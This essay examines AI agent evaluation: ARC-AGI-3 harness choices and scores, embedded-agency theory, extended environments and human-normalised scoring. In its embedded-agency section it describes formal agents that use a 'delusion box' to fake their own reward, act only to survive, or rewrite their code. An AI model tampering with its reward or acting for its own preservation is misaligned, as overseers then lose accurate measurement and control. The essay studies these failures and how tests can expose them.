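When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, it announced that official scores would not use a harness, meaning that every model would get the same short prompt, with no added tools or strategies. Some software still had to pass frames and actions between the model and the environment. The foundation argued that a future general intelligence will not need "task-specific external handholding" to approach a new task.

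It also had evidence from an experiment in which it hired researchers to build general harnesses around three of the public games, then tried these on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. One harness, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, the same model scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

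The foundation concluded that the model could read the frames and send valid actions, since it nearly mastered one game through the same connection. It also concluded that success with a hand-built harness on games its designers had seen did not carry over to unseen games. The TR87 result is good evidence for the first conclusion but an odd example for the second, because TR87 is not among the three games the foundation lists as the researchers' targets. If that list is complete, the harness succeeded on one unseen game and failed on another, so it did generalise to some extent.

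Official scores on ARC-AGI-3 were very low at first. Opus 4.6 led at launch with 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI was puzzled by Sol's 7.8%, because the model had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a much longer game, from the screen alone. Its researchers read some of Sol's attempts and found that it spent a long time on each move and made little progress. They traced much of the problem to the discarded reasoning and the rolling truncation.

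They then ran the 25 public games with retained reasoning and compaction switched on. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the smaller output supports its explanation, since a model that doesn't have to work out the game from scratch on every turn should write less. OpenAI published only a combined score for the settings, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

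It also doesn't show that Sol was better than Opus 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* set Sol's 38.3% beside Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's figure comes from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones. ARC Prize's launch paper describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, while its later testing policy describes them as harder.

In a reply that The Decoder also reported, François Chollet ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format, but he accepted general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He conceded that different settings for different developers create "a potential parity issue", which he thought acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. This was a large change from March, when the foundation had wanted identical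 conditions for every model.

### One model, two scores

On 3 September, ARC Prize published two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games, one using the Standard harness and one using the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is minimal, works the same way for every developer's models, and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for managing long conversations, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction. Neither gives the model extra tools or hints about the games.

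| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

Raising effort from medium to maximum increases the score by 24 points with the Standard harness but makes almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. The small variations with the Provider Adapter probably mean little, since ARC Prize runs each configuration only once. One plausible explanation for the difference between the harnesses is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct the game on every turn, so more thinking per turn partly substitutes for memory.

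Runs at higher reasoning effort also cost less, because Astra needed fewer moves and every move requires another call to the model. All eight runs still cost more than $10,000, the limit that ARC Prize's own policy sets for a single run. If ARC Prize strictly enforced that limit, the harness could also affect scores through cost, because a model that has to rethink the game on every turn would reach the limit sooner.

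According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". At that setting the model should have little private reasoning to retain, so compaction, or some other difference in how the adapter keeps the conversation, may explain more of the gap than retained reasoning does. TNW also reports that, across the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

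OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9%. TNW pointed out that many reports, including its own, had compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, so the new model adds 55 points and the adapter adds another 37. This split depends on which change is counted first. Nobody has published a semi-private score for Sol with the adapter, but if it were 40%, counting the adapter first would attribute 32 points to the adapter and 60 to the new model.

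The finding that Astra usually needs fewer actions than people also depends on the harness. It comes from a maximum-effort run with the adapter and covers only the levels Astra completed (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*).

### The ranking in December

ARC Prize's testing policy now provides for both harnesses because they "answer different evaluation questions", and it requires a label on each result. Faisal reports new scores from the 4 December announcement, but gives only a Standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. The model's other score below, 97.7%, is from ARC Prize's results list, which doesn't specify the harness. That score is so far above the Standard one that it presumably comes from an adapter.

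| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

Which model ranks first depends on the harness. Fable leads by 11 points with the Standard harness, while Astra leads by about two with adapters. Adapters also shrink the gap between the highest and lowest of the three models from 31 points to 2.5, so the benchmark barely distinguishes them.

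ARC Prize's results list shows one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, which makes differences in harness easy to miss. The scores for GPT-6, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match their adapter scores, while those for GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 date from before ARC Prize introduced the adapter. The list's jump from 30.2% in July to 99.95% in September therefore reflects both a new model and a new harness. The list also doesn't show whether Gemini 4 Carbon, at 99.1%, and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 5.8%, played under the same conditions.

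### Harnesses that do more than remember

The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ mainly in what they let the model remember. Research groups have built harnesses that also organise how the model thinks. *Continual Harness* describes one that gives the model, at each turn, the current frame as both a character grid and a picture, the recent history, and an overview of its stored memories, reusable skills and "subagents" (helper models it can call). The model can consult these before it makes a move.

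Others have the model write a simulation of the game. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, which has the model write a game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened, and use it to plan moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a similar system, OPINE-World, in which one agent plays while another rewrites the simulated game and looks for errors in it. OPINE-World scored 78.4% on the public games for $1,040.

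GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. However, Zeng and colleagues reran every game on which Sol scored below 80 at maximum effort and kept the higher score. Keeping the higher score inflates the average even if the extra effort has no effect. For example, a model that is equally likely to score 60 or 100 on a game has a true average of 80, but it would average 90 under this rule.

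TNW reports that the chip company NVIDIA built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level. This is NVIDIA's own result on the public games, so it isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's official 30.2% on the semi-private games. Developers can study the public games while they design a harness, and anyone can score 100% on them with the foundation's replay program.

That program is a harness that supplies all the competence. A random agent connected to it would also score 100%, because its choices would never reach the game. With other harnesses, a tester can estimate how much the harness contributes by substituting a weaker model. If the weaker model does almost as well, most of the skill is in the harness. Trying the same harness on a different kind of task would show whether that skill is general or specific to these games.

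Some systems from the 2026 competition handle memory in ways that fall between a plain record and a simulation. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first prize for a research paper on a system that stores everything the model has seen and done and lets it search the record with code. The model can still find a detail from the third move that seemed unimportant at the time, if it searches for it, whereas compaction requires choosing what to keep before the model needs it. In Frieder's system, the model's files of rules and reusable scripts remain available when the conversation becomes too long for it to read at once. He attributes his high scores to many design and training choices working together, not to any single component.

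### One harness for all, or the best for each

Using the same harness for every model keeps the developers' engineering out of the comparison. Under its policy, ARC Prize tries to give every test-taker, human or machine, the same procedure, so that nobody benefits from extra context or strategy. A common harness also works with models whose developers offer no special features. Outsiders can read the notes that a model carries forward, because they are plain text, but can't inspect retained reasoning.

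But the same software doesn't create the same conditions for every model. OpenAI trains its models in conversations that retain their reasoning, so a harness that discards it removes something they have learned to rely on. A model that habitually writes its conclusions into its replies loses less. Part of Fable's lead with the Standard harness may come from this difference in writing habits. The July harness may also have differed between models. According to The Decoder, people disputed whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude.

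Testing each model with its developer's best general harness is closer to how customers use the model. It also follows Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's principle of judging each agent in the configuration where it does best. Chollet requires the harness's features to be general and open to all customers, to stop developers from building the solution into the harness.

These conditions are hard to enforce. The ARC Prize Foundation acknowledges that commercial models may use tools on the developer's servers, where outsiders can't see them. It also expects the best ideas from independent harnesses to end up there. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. This began as an outside technique for GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1. A simulation-builder like Schema's counts as outside help when a research group wraps it around a model, but it would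 count as part of the model if the developer moved a general version onto its servers. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether a developer had added a general-purpose feature with ARC-AGI-3 in mind.

Publishing both scores is the best of the three options because the difference between them is informative. From Gemini 4 Argon's 48-point gap, a customer can learn that its performance depends heavily on how the surrounding software handles memory. But newspapers and developers will tend to quote the higher score, as they did in September. The two harnesses also differ in more than one respect, so the gap alone doesn't show which difference caused it. A better experiment would run each model four times, once for each combination of reasoning retained or discarded and old messages summarised or deleted, and keep everything else the same. For a model like Astra this could cost over $100,000 on the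 semi-private games, so the experiment may have to use the public ones.

### Pen and paper

A harness can help an agent in the way that pen and paper help a person with arithmetic, or in the way that a calculator does. Someone who multiplies 47 by 86 in their head has to remember 282 (47 × 6) while working out 3,760 (47 × 80), and then add the two. Paper makes this much easier, but the person still does all the arithmetic. Whether an examiner should allow paper depends on whether the test is of arithmetic or of memory. A calculator is different because it does the multiplication itself.

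In this comparison, a file of notes is like paper. Schema is more like a programmable computer, which helps only a person who can write the right program. Retained reasoning doesn't fit the comparison as well, because for people it is ordinary memory. The people who tested ARC-AGI-3 had no external tools, but they remembered their thoughts from one move to the next.

A closer human counterpart to the Standard harness would be a relay in which a new player makes each move after looking at the recent frames and reading earlier players' notes. A relay of intelligent people would probably need more moves than one person playing alone. It would do best if everyone wrote clear notes, a useful skill that the human baseline didn't require.

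The adapter can give a model a better memory than a person has by letting it reread dozens of frames cell by cell, whereas a person remembers only roughly where things were. ARC Prize could measure how much this helps by giving some of its human testers a pen, paper and a scrollable record of their earlier frames, and counting how many fewer moves they need than the other testers.

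## The assumption that the agent stands outside its environment

In Legg and Hutter's formalism, only observations, rewards and actions pass between agent and environment, wherever the tester draws the line between the two. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare this to playing a video game. Players watch the screen and press buttons, and they don't believe that the game is simulating them.

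In this formalism, an environment can react to an agent's every move or stop all rewards forever, but it can't read or change the agent's fixed rule π. It therefore can't damage the agent's memory, copy the agent, or look up what the agent would do in a situation that hasn't arisen. The agent also can't rewrite its own program or tamper with its reward signal, and its computation uses none of the environment's time, memory or electricity.

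Real machines have none of these guarantees. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) points out that any agent that is part of its environment and has versatile actuators, such as arms and fingers, could in principle change its own source code.

### Environments that can reach the agent

The AI researchers Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed these guarantees one at a time from agents modelled on AIXI. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), the agent can modify its own code, and the environment can read that code but not change it. In Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), the environment can also rewrite the agent's code, and the agent has a "delusion box" that lets it replace its own inputs, including the reward.

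Suppose a maze gives 1 point for reaching the exit, and an agent can use the box to set its reward to 1 in every round. If the agent maximises reward, it has no reason to look for the exit. The only remaining threat to its reward is a change to its code. Ring and Orseau found that, under reasonable conditions, such an agent behaves exactly like one designed only to survive. Of the four kinds of agent they compared, only the one that seeks knowledge behaved as expected, presumably because false inputs teach it nothing. If the tester scores agents by the reward they receive, an agent that uses the box gets full marks without showing whether it can solve mazes.

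In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) thought that a robot controlled by AIXI would probably not "take drugs" in this way, because it would lose too much later reward by dying early. But an agent that can feed itself reward and also keep itself running would not lose that later reward, and Ring and Orseau's agent does both.

A real agent's memory is also vulnerable, because it sits in a physical device that other things can alter. Orseau and Ring (2012) show in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that in some environments that can alter the agent's memory, only truly random behaviour is optimal. For example, an agent may have to go straight on at the first of two identical junctions and turn at the second, with the environment wiping its memory in between. An agent with a fixed rule always fails because it does the same thing at both junctions, while one that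 tosses a coin at each succeeds a quarter of the time. With an intact memory, a fixed rule would succeed every time.

### The environment computes the agent

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) removed the separation between agent and environment completely, in two steps. First, the agent shares its storage with the environment. Then the environment also performs all of the agent's computations. At each time step, the environment produces the next version of the agent, which may be the same program, a damaged one, or nothing that works. The agent receives no separate observations. If a camera records an image, the environment has produced a slightly different agent with that image in its memory.

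The value of a series of agents π₁…πₜ is then

V(π₁…πₜ) = Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | π₁…πₜ) [γₜ₊₁ u(π₁…πₜ₊₁) + V(π₁…πₜ₊₁)]

The sum runs over every agent that the environment could produce next, and ρ is the probability of each. The utility u measures how good the series is so far, and γ is a discount. The most intelligent agent is the starting program π₁ with the highest value among programs up to a certain length. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that without this limit, the best program might be infinitely long if nothing is known about the environment.

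Suppose a robot can run one of two programs. Program A earns 10 points a step but makes the processor so hot that, at each step, A has a 10% chance of turning into a program that earns nothing. Program B earns 6 points a step and runs cool. Without discounting, A is slightly ahead after nine steps, with an expected 55.1 points to B's 54. After 20 steps, A's expected total is 79 points and B's is 120. A standard environment can't reproduce this, because it receives only the agent's actions, not the heat produced in choosing them.

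The definition covers damage, self-modification and limited resources, but nobody can calculate it for the real world. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". Wyeth and Hutter think the model captures every problem of embeddedness but doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

Placing the agent inside its environment changes how a self-improving agent would have to reason. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, note that AIXI is built on the assumption that its future versions will choose well. In Orseau and Ring's framework, future versions are part of the environment, so the agent would have to convince itself that they will behave as it wants.

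### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She has no fixed input and output channels, she is smaller than her world, she can think about and change herself, and she is made of the same material as everything else.

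Each of these facts violates an assumption of the standard theory. AIXI starts with a list of possible environments that includes the true one and rules out those that don't fit its experience. Emmy can't store even one complete model of a world that contains her, so the true environment is never on her list. If she builds a more capable successor, she has to make sure it shares her goals even though she can't fully understand it. And if she sets up a part of herself to make money for some larger purpose, that part may pursue money at the expense of the purpose.

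Even choosing the best action becomes hard to define. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take a $5 or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code, which makes it search for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

The agent would take the $5 if it could prove the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0." The first half of the statement would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent doesn't take the $10 and logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. So a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, if the agent can prove that a proof of the statement would make it true, then it can prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent therefore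 finds the proof and takes the $5.

An agent that sometimes picked a note at random would discover its mistake, but this one never does. The example is artificial, since few agents act only on proofs. It still shows why the instruction to take "the action with the highest reward" is clear for Alexei, who can treat the game as a function of his button presses, but not clear for an agent that can work out in advance what it will do.

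### Universal agents that predict themselves

Theorists have since tried to adapt AIXI so that it is part of its environment. Ordinary AIXI predicts observations and rewards but treats its actions as free choices. Wyeth and Hutter examined "joint AIXI", which predicts all three as a single sequence, as if the same laws produced them. Its actions then count as evidence about which environment it is in.

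Researchers had usually assumed that joint AIXI fails, and Wyeth and Hutter wanted a proof. They used about the simplest environment possible, in which the action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. For some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole run of correct rewards falls to zero, although a person would see the pattern at once. But in the proof, an adversary chooses the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself. With a correction that makes its probabilities add up to 1, joint AIXI eventually predicts any deterministic environment correctly, even when an adversary chooses the actions. These results therefore only partly confirm the assumed failure.

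Another obstacle is that AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable environments, so none of them can contain an agent like itself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute addressed this with a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. An AIXI with access to it can consider worlds that contain other such AIXIs. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as an excellent approach, but the agent still has unlimited computing power, so the theory doesn't cover agents whose computing power is limited.

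### Environments that simulate the agent

All of these theories are hard to turn into a test. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) proposes a change small enough to program. It keeps the ordinary loop but gives the environment access to the agent's rule, π, so that μ(history) becomes μ(π, history). Such an "extended environment" can run a copy of the agent to find out what it would do in another situation, and set the reward accordingly.

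In the Tempting Button game, the agent sees a button in a quarter of the rounds. Pushing it earns 1 point, and not pushing it loses 1. In the other rounds there is no button, and the agent's action doesn't affect its reward. Instead, the environment shows a copy of the agent the same history, but with a button in the latest round. If the copy pushes it, the real agent loses 1 point. Otherwise, the real agent gains 1.

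Over 100 rounds, an agent that pushes every button can expect to gain 25 points in the rounds with a button and lose 75 in the rounds without one, for a total of −50. An agent that never pushes can expect to lose 25 and gain 75, for a total of +50. More generally, an agent that pushes a share q of buttons, real and simulated, averages 0.5 − q points a round. Yet whenever a button appears, pushing it earns 2 points more than leaving it and has no later consequences.

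Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning programs for 100,000 steps each and repeated the test five times:

| Agent | Average reward per round |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 |
| DQN | −0.467 |
| A2C | −0.498 |
| PPO | −0.242 |

By the formula above, A2C did about as badly as an agent that pushes nearly every button, and PPO as badly as one that pushes about 74% of them. An agent that tossed a coin at every button would have averaged zero, so all four did worse than chance. This is expected, because the agents learn from the rewards that follow their actions, and the penalty never follows the push that explains it.

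An ordinary environment can't imitate this by rewinding the game and showing the agent a button, because the agent would remember the first run. Alexander and colleagues also prove that two agents can behave identically in every situation they can actually encounter, and so have the same universal intelligence, but score differently in an extended environment. For example, the environment might reward an agent for what it would do just after an action that it never takes. Alexander and colleagues propose measuring self-reflection by summing an agent's scores over all suitable extended environments, weighted by simplicity as in Legg and Hutter's formula.

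They also tried to improve the agents with a "reality check". Before acting, the modified agent checks whether it would have taken every action in the recorded history. If not, it treats the history as unreal and repeats its first action from then on. The check never changes how the agent acts in real play, but it changes how a simulation of the agent acts. They tested it on DQN and PPO in two games that combined CartPole, the pole-balancing task, with an extended environment. One of the games penalised the agent for acting differently from how it would have acted if all its past rewards had been zero. The reality check significantly improved both programs' scores in both games.

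The improvement is weak evidence of self-reflection. The simulated copy of the agent soon finds an action in its history that it wouldn't have taken, so it freezes. The environment then rewards one fixed action, which is easy to learn. The researchers' modification made the agent simpler to simulate, and the learning program didn't have to discover anything about itself. Alexander and colleagues reply that checking one's past actions is a self-reflective process. They concede that whether the check raises an agent's overall score depends on the reference machine.

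### Bennett's interpreter

Extended environments treat the agent as a program that the tester can copy and run elsewhere. The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett objects that a program has no behaviour of its own. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), Bennett writes the outcome of a test as f₃(f₂(f₁)). The software is f₁, the interpreter that turns it into behaviour, such as a computer or a robot's body, is f₂, and the world in which it succeeds or fails is f₃. Changing f₂ can change the result while f₁ stays the same, so a score can't be attributed to f₁ alone.

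Suppose a program that always outputs 1 controls a robot, and the robot earns a point for every step forward. The program gets a perfect score if the wiring translates 1 as "forward" and zero if it translates 1 as "back".

Bennett compares the idea of a software mind to René Descartes's view that an immaterial mind controls the body through the pineal gland. In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), he extends the objection from Legg and Hutter's measure to Chollet's, since both rely on Kolmogorov complexity. He considers the known dependence of universal intelligence on the reference machine to be one case of this larger problem.

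He is right that a score describes the whole arrangement, but a tester can still compare two programs on the same robot in the same world. Scores also depend less on the interpreter, f₂, when programs learn. A program that tries one output, gets no reward and switches to the other loses one point in 100 to an unfavorable f₂, while a program that always outputs 1 may lose all 100. A test could also include a wide range of interpreters.

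Bennett's own proposal describes mind, body and world together as one system, and measures intelligence by the range of tasks the system can complete. He also recommends choosing, among the rules that solve a task, the one that rules out as little else as possible. This "weakest" rule need not be the shortest. In his experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing the weakest rule improved the rate of generalisation by 110–500% compared with choosing the simplest. But how much a rule leaves open depends on the vocabulary that describes the system, and Bennett's upper limit on intelligence holds for a fixed vocabulary. His proposal therefore still depends on a choice, in this case the choice of vocabulary.

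*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) models the environment as a universal computer that also runs the agent, and uses that same environment as the reference machine for measuring the complexity of the agent's behaviour. The theorist therefore doesn't have to choose a reference machine within a given environment, but scores from different environments would still be based on different reference machines.

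### Where the agent ends

Part of the difficulty is that reinforcement learning has no standard model of an agent, only particular examples such as Q-learning. It does have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, which has many variants. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* calls this focus on environments the "environment spotlight". Legg and Hutter's formal agent, π, doesn't provide the missing model, because it applies equally to a thermostat and a person and leaves out bodies, resources and boundaries.

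The second dogma the paper criticizes is treating learning as the search for a solution, after which learning can stop. In the room with ten doors, an agent that has found the prize has nothing more to learn. If the prize moved from time to time, the agent would have to keep adapting, and a test that ended with the first success wouldn't show whether it could. The paper doesn't say how to score an agent in a world with no final solution. The third dogma is the reward hypothesis. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) look to biology for the missing account of the agent. They propose evolution's open-ended search for novelty as a model of adaptation, and theories of the origin of life as a basis for agency.

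A more radical answer is that there is no single fact about where agents are. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that an observer has to settle four things before calling a system an agent: where its boundary lies, whether it is the source of its actions, whether it has a goal, and whether it adapts. Each answer depends on a choice that the system doesn't determine. The paper calls these four choices together a reference frame.

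The physicist Niels Bohr illustrated the boundary problem with a stick, which may belong to the person using it or to the surroundings, depending on the activity. The boundary of a software agent is similarly ambiguous. An observer can draw it around a whole neural network and its random number generator, or only around the last few layers, and quantities such as the best policy can change with that choice. Attributing goals is also ambiguous. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° fits the description of a device whose goal is 20°, and a rock can be said to have the "goal" of rolling downhill. To exclude such cases, the observer needs a further principle, such as requiring that talk of goals help predict what the system does.

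Abel and colleagues present a philosophical argument rather than a proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame. Their argument doesn't make scores arbitrary, because once a tester has fixed the frame, the result is as objective as a speed measured relative to the ground.

### A boundary that is good enough

This suggests a defence of ordinary tests, which is that their boundary only needs to be adequate for their purpose, even if it doesn't exist in nature. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) criticises the split between agent and environment as a strong assumption, but still calls this framing of intelligence "reasonable and pragmatic". The defence is convincing for a test of whether a model can work out the rules of a game. The game and the model run on different computers, and if neither can alter the other, a more realistic theory would add nothing to the result.

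The reply fails for abilities that concern the boundary. A test with a sealed boundary can't show whether an agent protects its memory and hardware, leaves its reward signal alone when it could seize it, or changes its own program sensibly. It also can't show whether an agent knows when further thought isn't worth the resources, or how it deals with someone who can predict it.

A designer can restore some of this by moving part of the agent into the game. With the clock that advances one second for every 64 tokens, thinking uses up game time. A game could also store the model's notes where fire or a rival can destroy them. But such a test covers only the dangers its designer thought of, and the rest of the agent remains outside the game, where nothing in it can do harm.

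### Other agents in the environment

The standard loop can include other agents. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that a game with several players becomes an ordinary environment for one of them once the other players' rules are fixed. The other players can still learn, as long as they respond only to what happens in the game. The method fails if their behaviour depends on who the tested agent is, for instance because they have read its code or are copies of it.

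In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Over ten rounds, an agent that always cooperates scores 30 against a copy of itself, and an agent that always defects scores 10 against its own copy. If the two play each other, the cooperator scores 0 and the defector 50. A tester who has each agent play its own copy will therefore rank the cooperator first, while one who has the two play each other will rank the defector first. In the first test, the agents also face different environments, because they have different opponents.

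Researchers also disagree about how an agent should play against a copy of itself. Classical game theory recommends defecting in a single round, because defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent facing an exact copy should cooperate, because the copy will make the same choice and each will earn 3 points if they cooperate but 1 point if they defect. Critics object that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. A tester who uses the classical answer as the standard will mark down an agent that cooperates, even though it earns more against its copy than a defector earns against its own.

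Meulemans and colleagues build this reasoning into agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. It also has reason to expect similar agents to exist, because a world that runs one program twice has a shorter description than one that runs two unrelated programs.

For the predictions to become accurate, each agent's list of possible worlds must include the true one, which contains the other agent. This requirement is circular because adding the second agent's rule to the first agent's list may change the first agent's own best rule. The second agent then has to revise its list, which may change its rule, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues proved that a predictor exists that avoids this circularity, because it can consistently predict worlds whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

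A tester can give every agent the same opponents and reset them before each game, so that they have no information about the agent. That makes the scores comparable, but it removes reputation from the test. A model that bargains well with strangers may do badly against opponents that have learned from its earlier negotiations the price at which it gives in. To test this, the tester has to show the opponents those records, which makes the scores less comparable because each model then faces opponents prepared specifically for it.

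## Scores that compare people, animals and machines

Even when two agents play the same games under the same rules, their results can be hard to compare because games award points at different rates. In results that DeepMind published in 2015, the learning program DQN averaged 401 points in the Atari game *Breakout* and 72 in *Boxing*, but it may still have played *Boxing* better. Most testers deal with this by measuring an agent's result against a human one. The score then depends on which people played, how much they had practised and how the tester combines scores across games.

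### Atari scores as a percentage of a human's

Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues reported the DeepMind results in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. They converted the points in each of 49 games into a human-normalised score:

(agent − random) / (human − random)

An agent scores 0% if it only matches random play and 100% if it matches the human player. In Boxing, random play averaged 0.1 points, the human 4.3 and DQN 71.8. DQN therefore beat random play by 71.7 points and the human beat it by 4.2, which gives DQN a score of 1,707%. In Breakout it scored 1,327%. Subtracting the random score sets zero at the level of chance, which is also the purpose of using balanced environments.

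The human player was one professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played about 20 episodes of up to five minutes each. DQN trained on each game for the equivalent of about 38 days of play. A score of 100% therefore means that a program with weeks of practice did as well as a person with two hours.

A stronger player would have changed the results a great deal. The tester averaged 31.8 points in Breakout, while the human record is 864. Using the record as the baseline lowers DQN's score from 1,327% to 46%. Marin Toromanoff and colleagues recommended comparing agents with human records in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), because the usual human scores are far below what good players achieve.

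The formula also becomes unstable when the human tester barely beats random play. In *Video Pinball*, random play averaged 16,257 points, the tester 17,298 and DQN 42,684. Because the tester's lead was only 1,041 points, DQN's normalized score was 2,539%. If the tester had averaged 1,000 points more, that score would have fallen by about half, to 1,295%, with no change in DQN's play.

Such scores can dominate an average. Video Pinball alone adds 52 percentage points to DQN's mean over the 49 games. An agent would have to go from random play to human level in about 25 other games to gain as much. Many researchers therefore report the median score instead. But an agent could score zero in almost half the games without lowering its median, as Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues noted in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021).

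Two DeepMind programs from 2020 rank differently depending on how their scores are averaged. Agent57 was the first program to beat the standard human scores in all 57 games of a larger Atari set. MuZero had a higher mean and median, but fell short of the human score in six games and scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*. If each game's score is capped at 100%, the human level, Agent57 averages 100% and MuZero about 90%. The cap favors breadth, which a test of general intelligence should measure, but it also hides differences above the human level.

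Newer tests still use very different people as their standard. *VISTA* (2026) compares models with the median online recruit on AI GameStore, but on a set of visual puzzles it compares them with the average of 16 adults who all had at least a bachelor's degree. Zeng and colleagues used an even more selective group for MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms in which players collect up to 100 gems. They compared their agent with the median of the 50 best human entries, which is 29 gems. The best players collected 80, so an agent with 29 gems scores 100% against the group's median but 36% against its best members. Practice also varied widely, from under an hour of play to 286 hours across the 50 entries.

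### Relative Human Action Efficiency

ARC-AGI-3 has no points to normalise, so the ARC Prize Foundation compares numbers of actions instead. Its measure is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"), and begins with a score for each level:

level score = (h/a)²

Here h is the human baseline for the level and a is the number of actions the agent took. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1% for the level, and an agent that doesn't complete the level gets zero.

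The game's score is the average of these, weighted by level number. Suppose a game has five levels and people need 10 actions for each. An agent takes 10, 20, 20 and 40 actions on the first four levels and fails the last. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.0625 and 0, so its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.0625 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 2.5/15 ≈ 17%

The same run would look very different under other reasonable rules:

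| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of levels completed | 80% |
| Share of levels completed, with later levels weighted more | 67% |
| Average of h/a, with all levels equal | 45% |
| Average of h/a, with later levels weighted more | 30% |
| Average of (h/a)², with later levels weighted more (the rule in use) | 17% |

The foundation scores levels separately because they differ so much in length. In one public game, people need about 50 actions to finish the sixth level and fewer than five to finish the first. Five wasted actions are a small inefficiency on the long level, but in a combined count they would outweigh everything the agent did on the short one.

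This can produce scores that seem inconsistent with the total action counts. Zeng and colleagues report results for two models using their software, Schema, on a public game with seven levels and a combined human baseline of 317 actions. Claude Fable 5 took 210 actions and scored 94.7%, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 900 and scored 87.0%. Squaring the ratio of the human total to Sol's would have given Sol only 12%. Sol presumably wasted most of its actions on one or two levels and played the others very efficiently.

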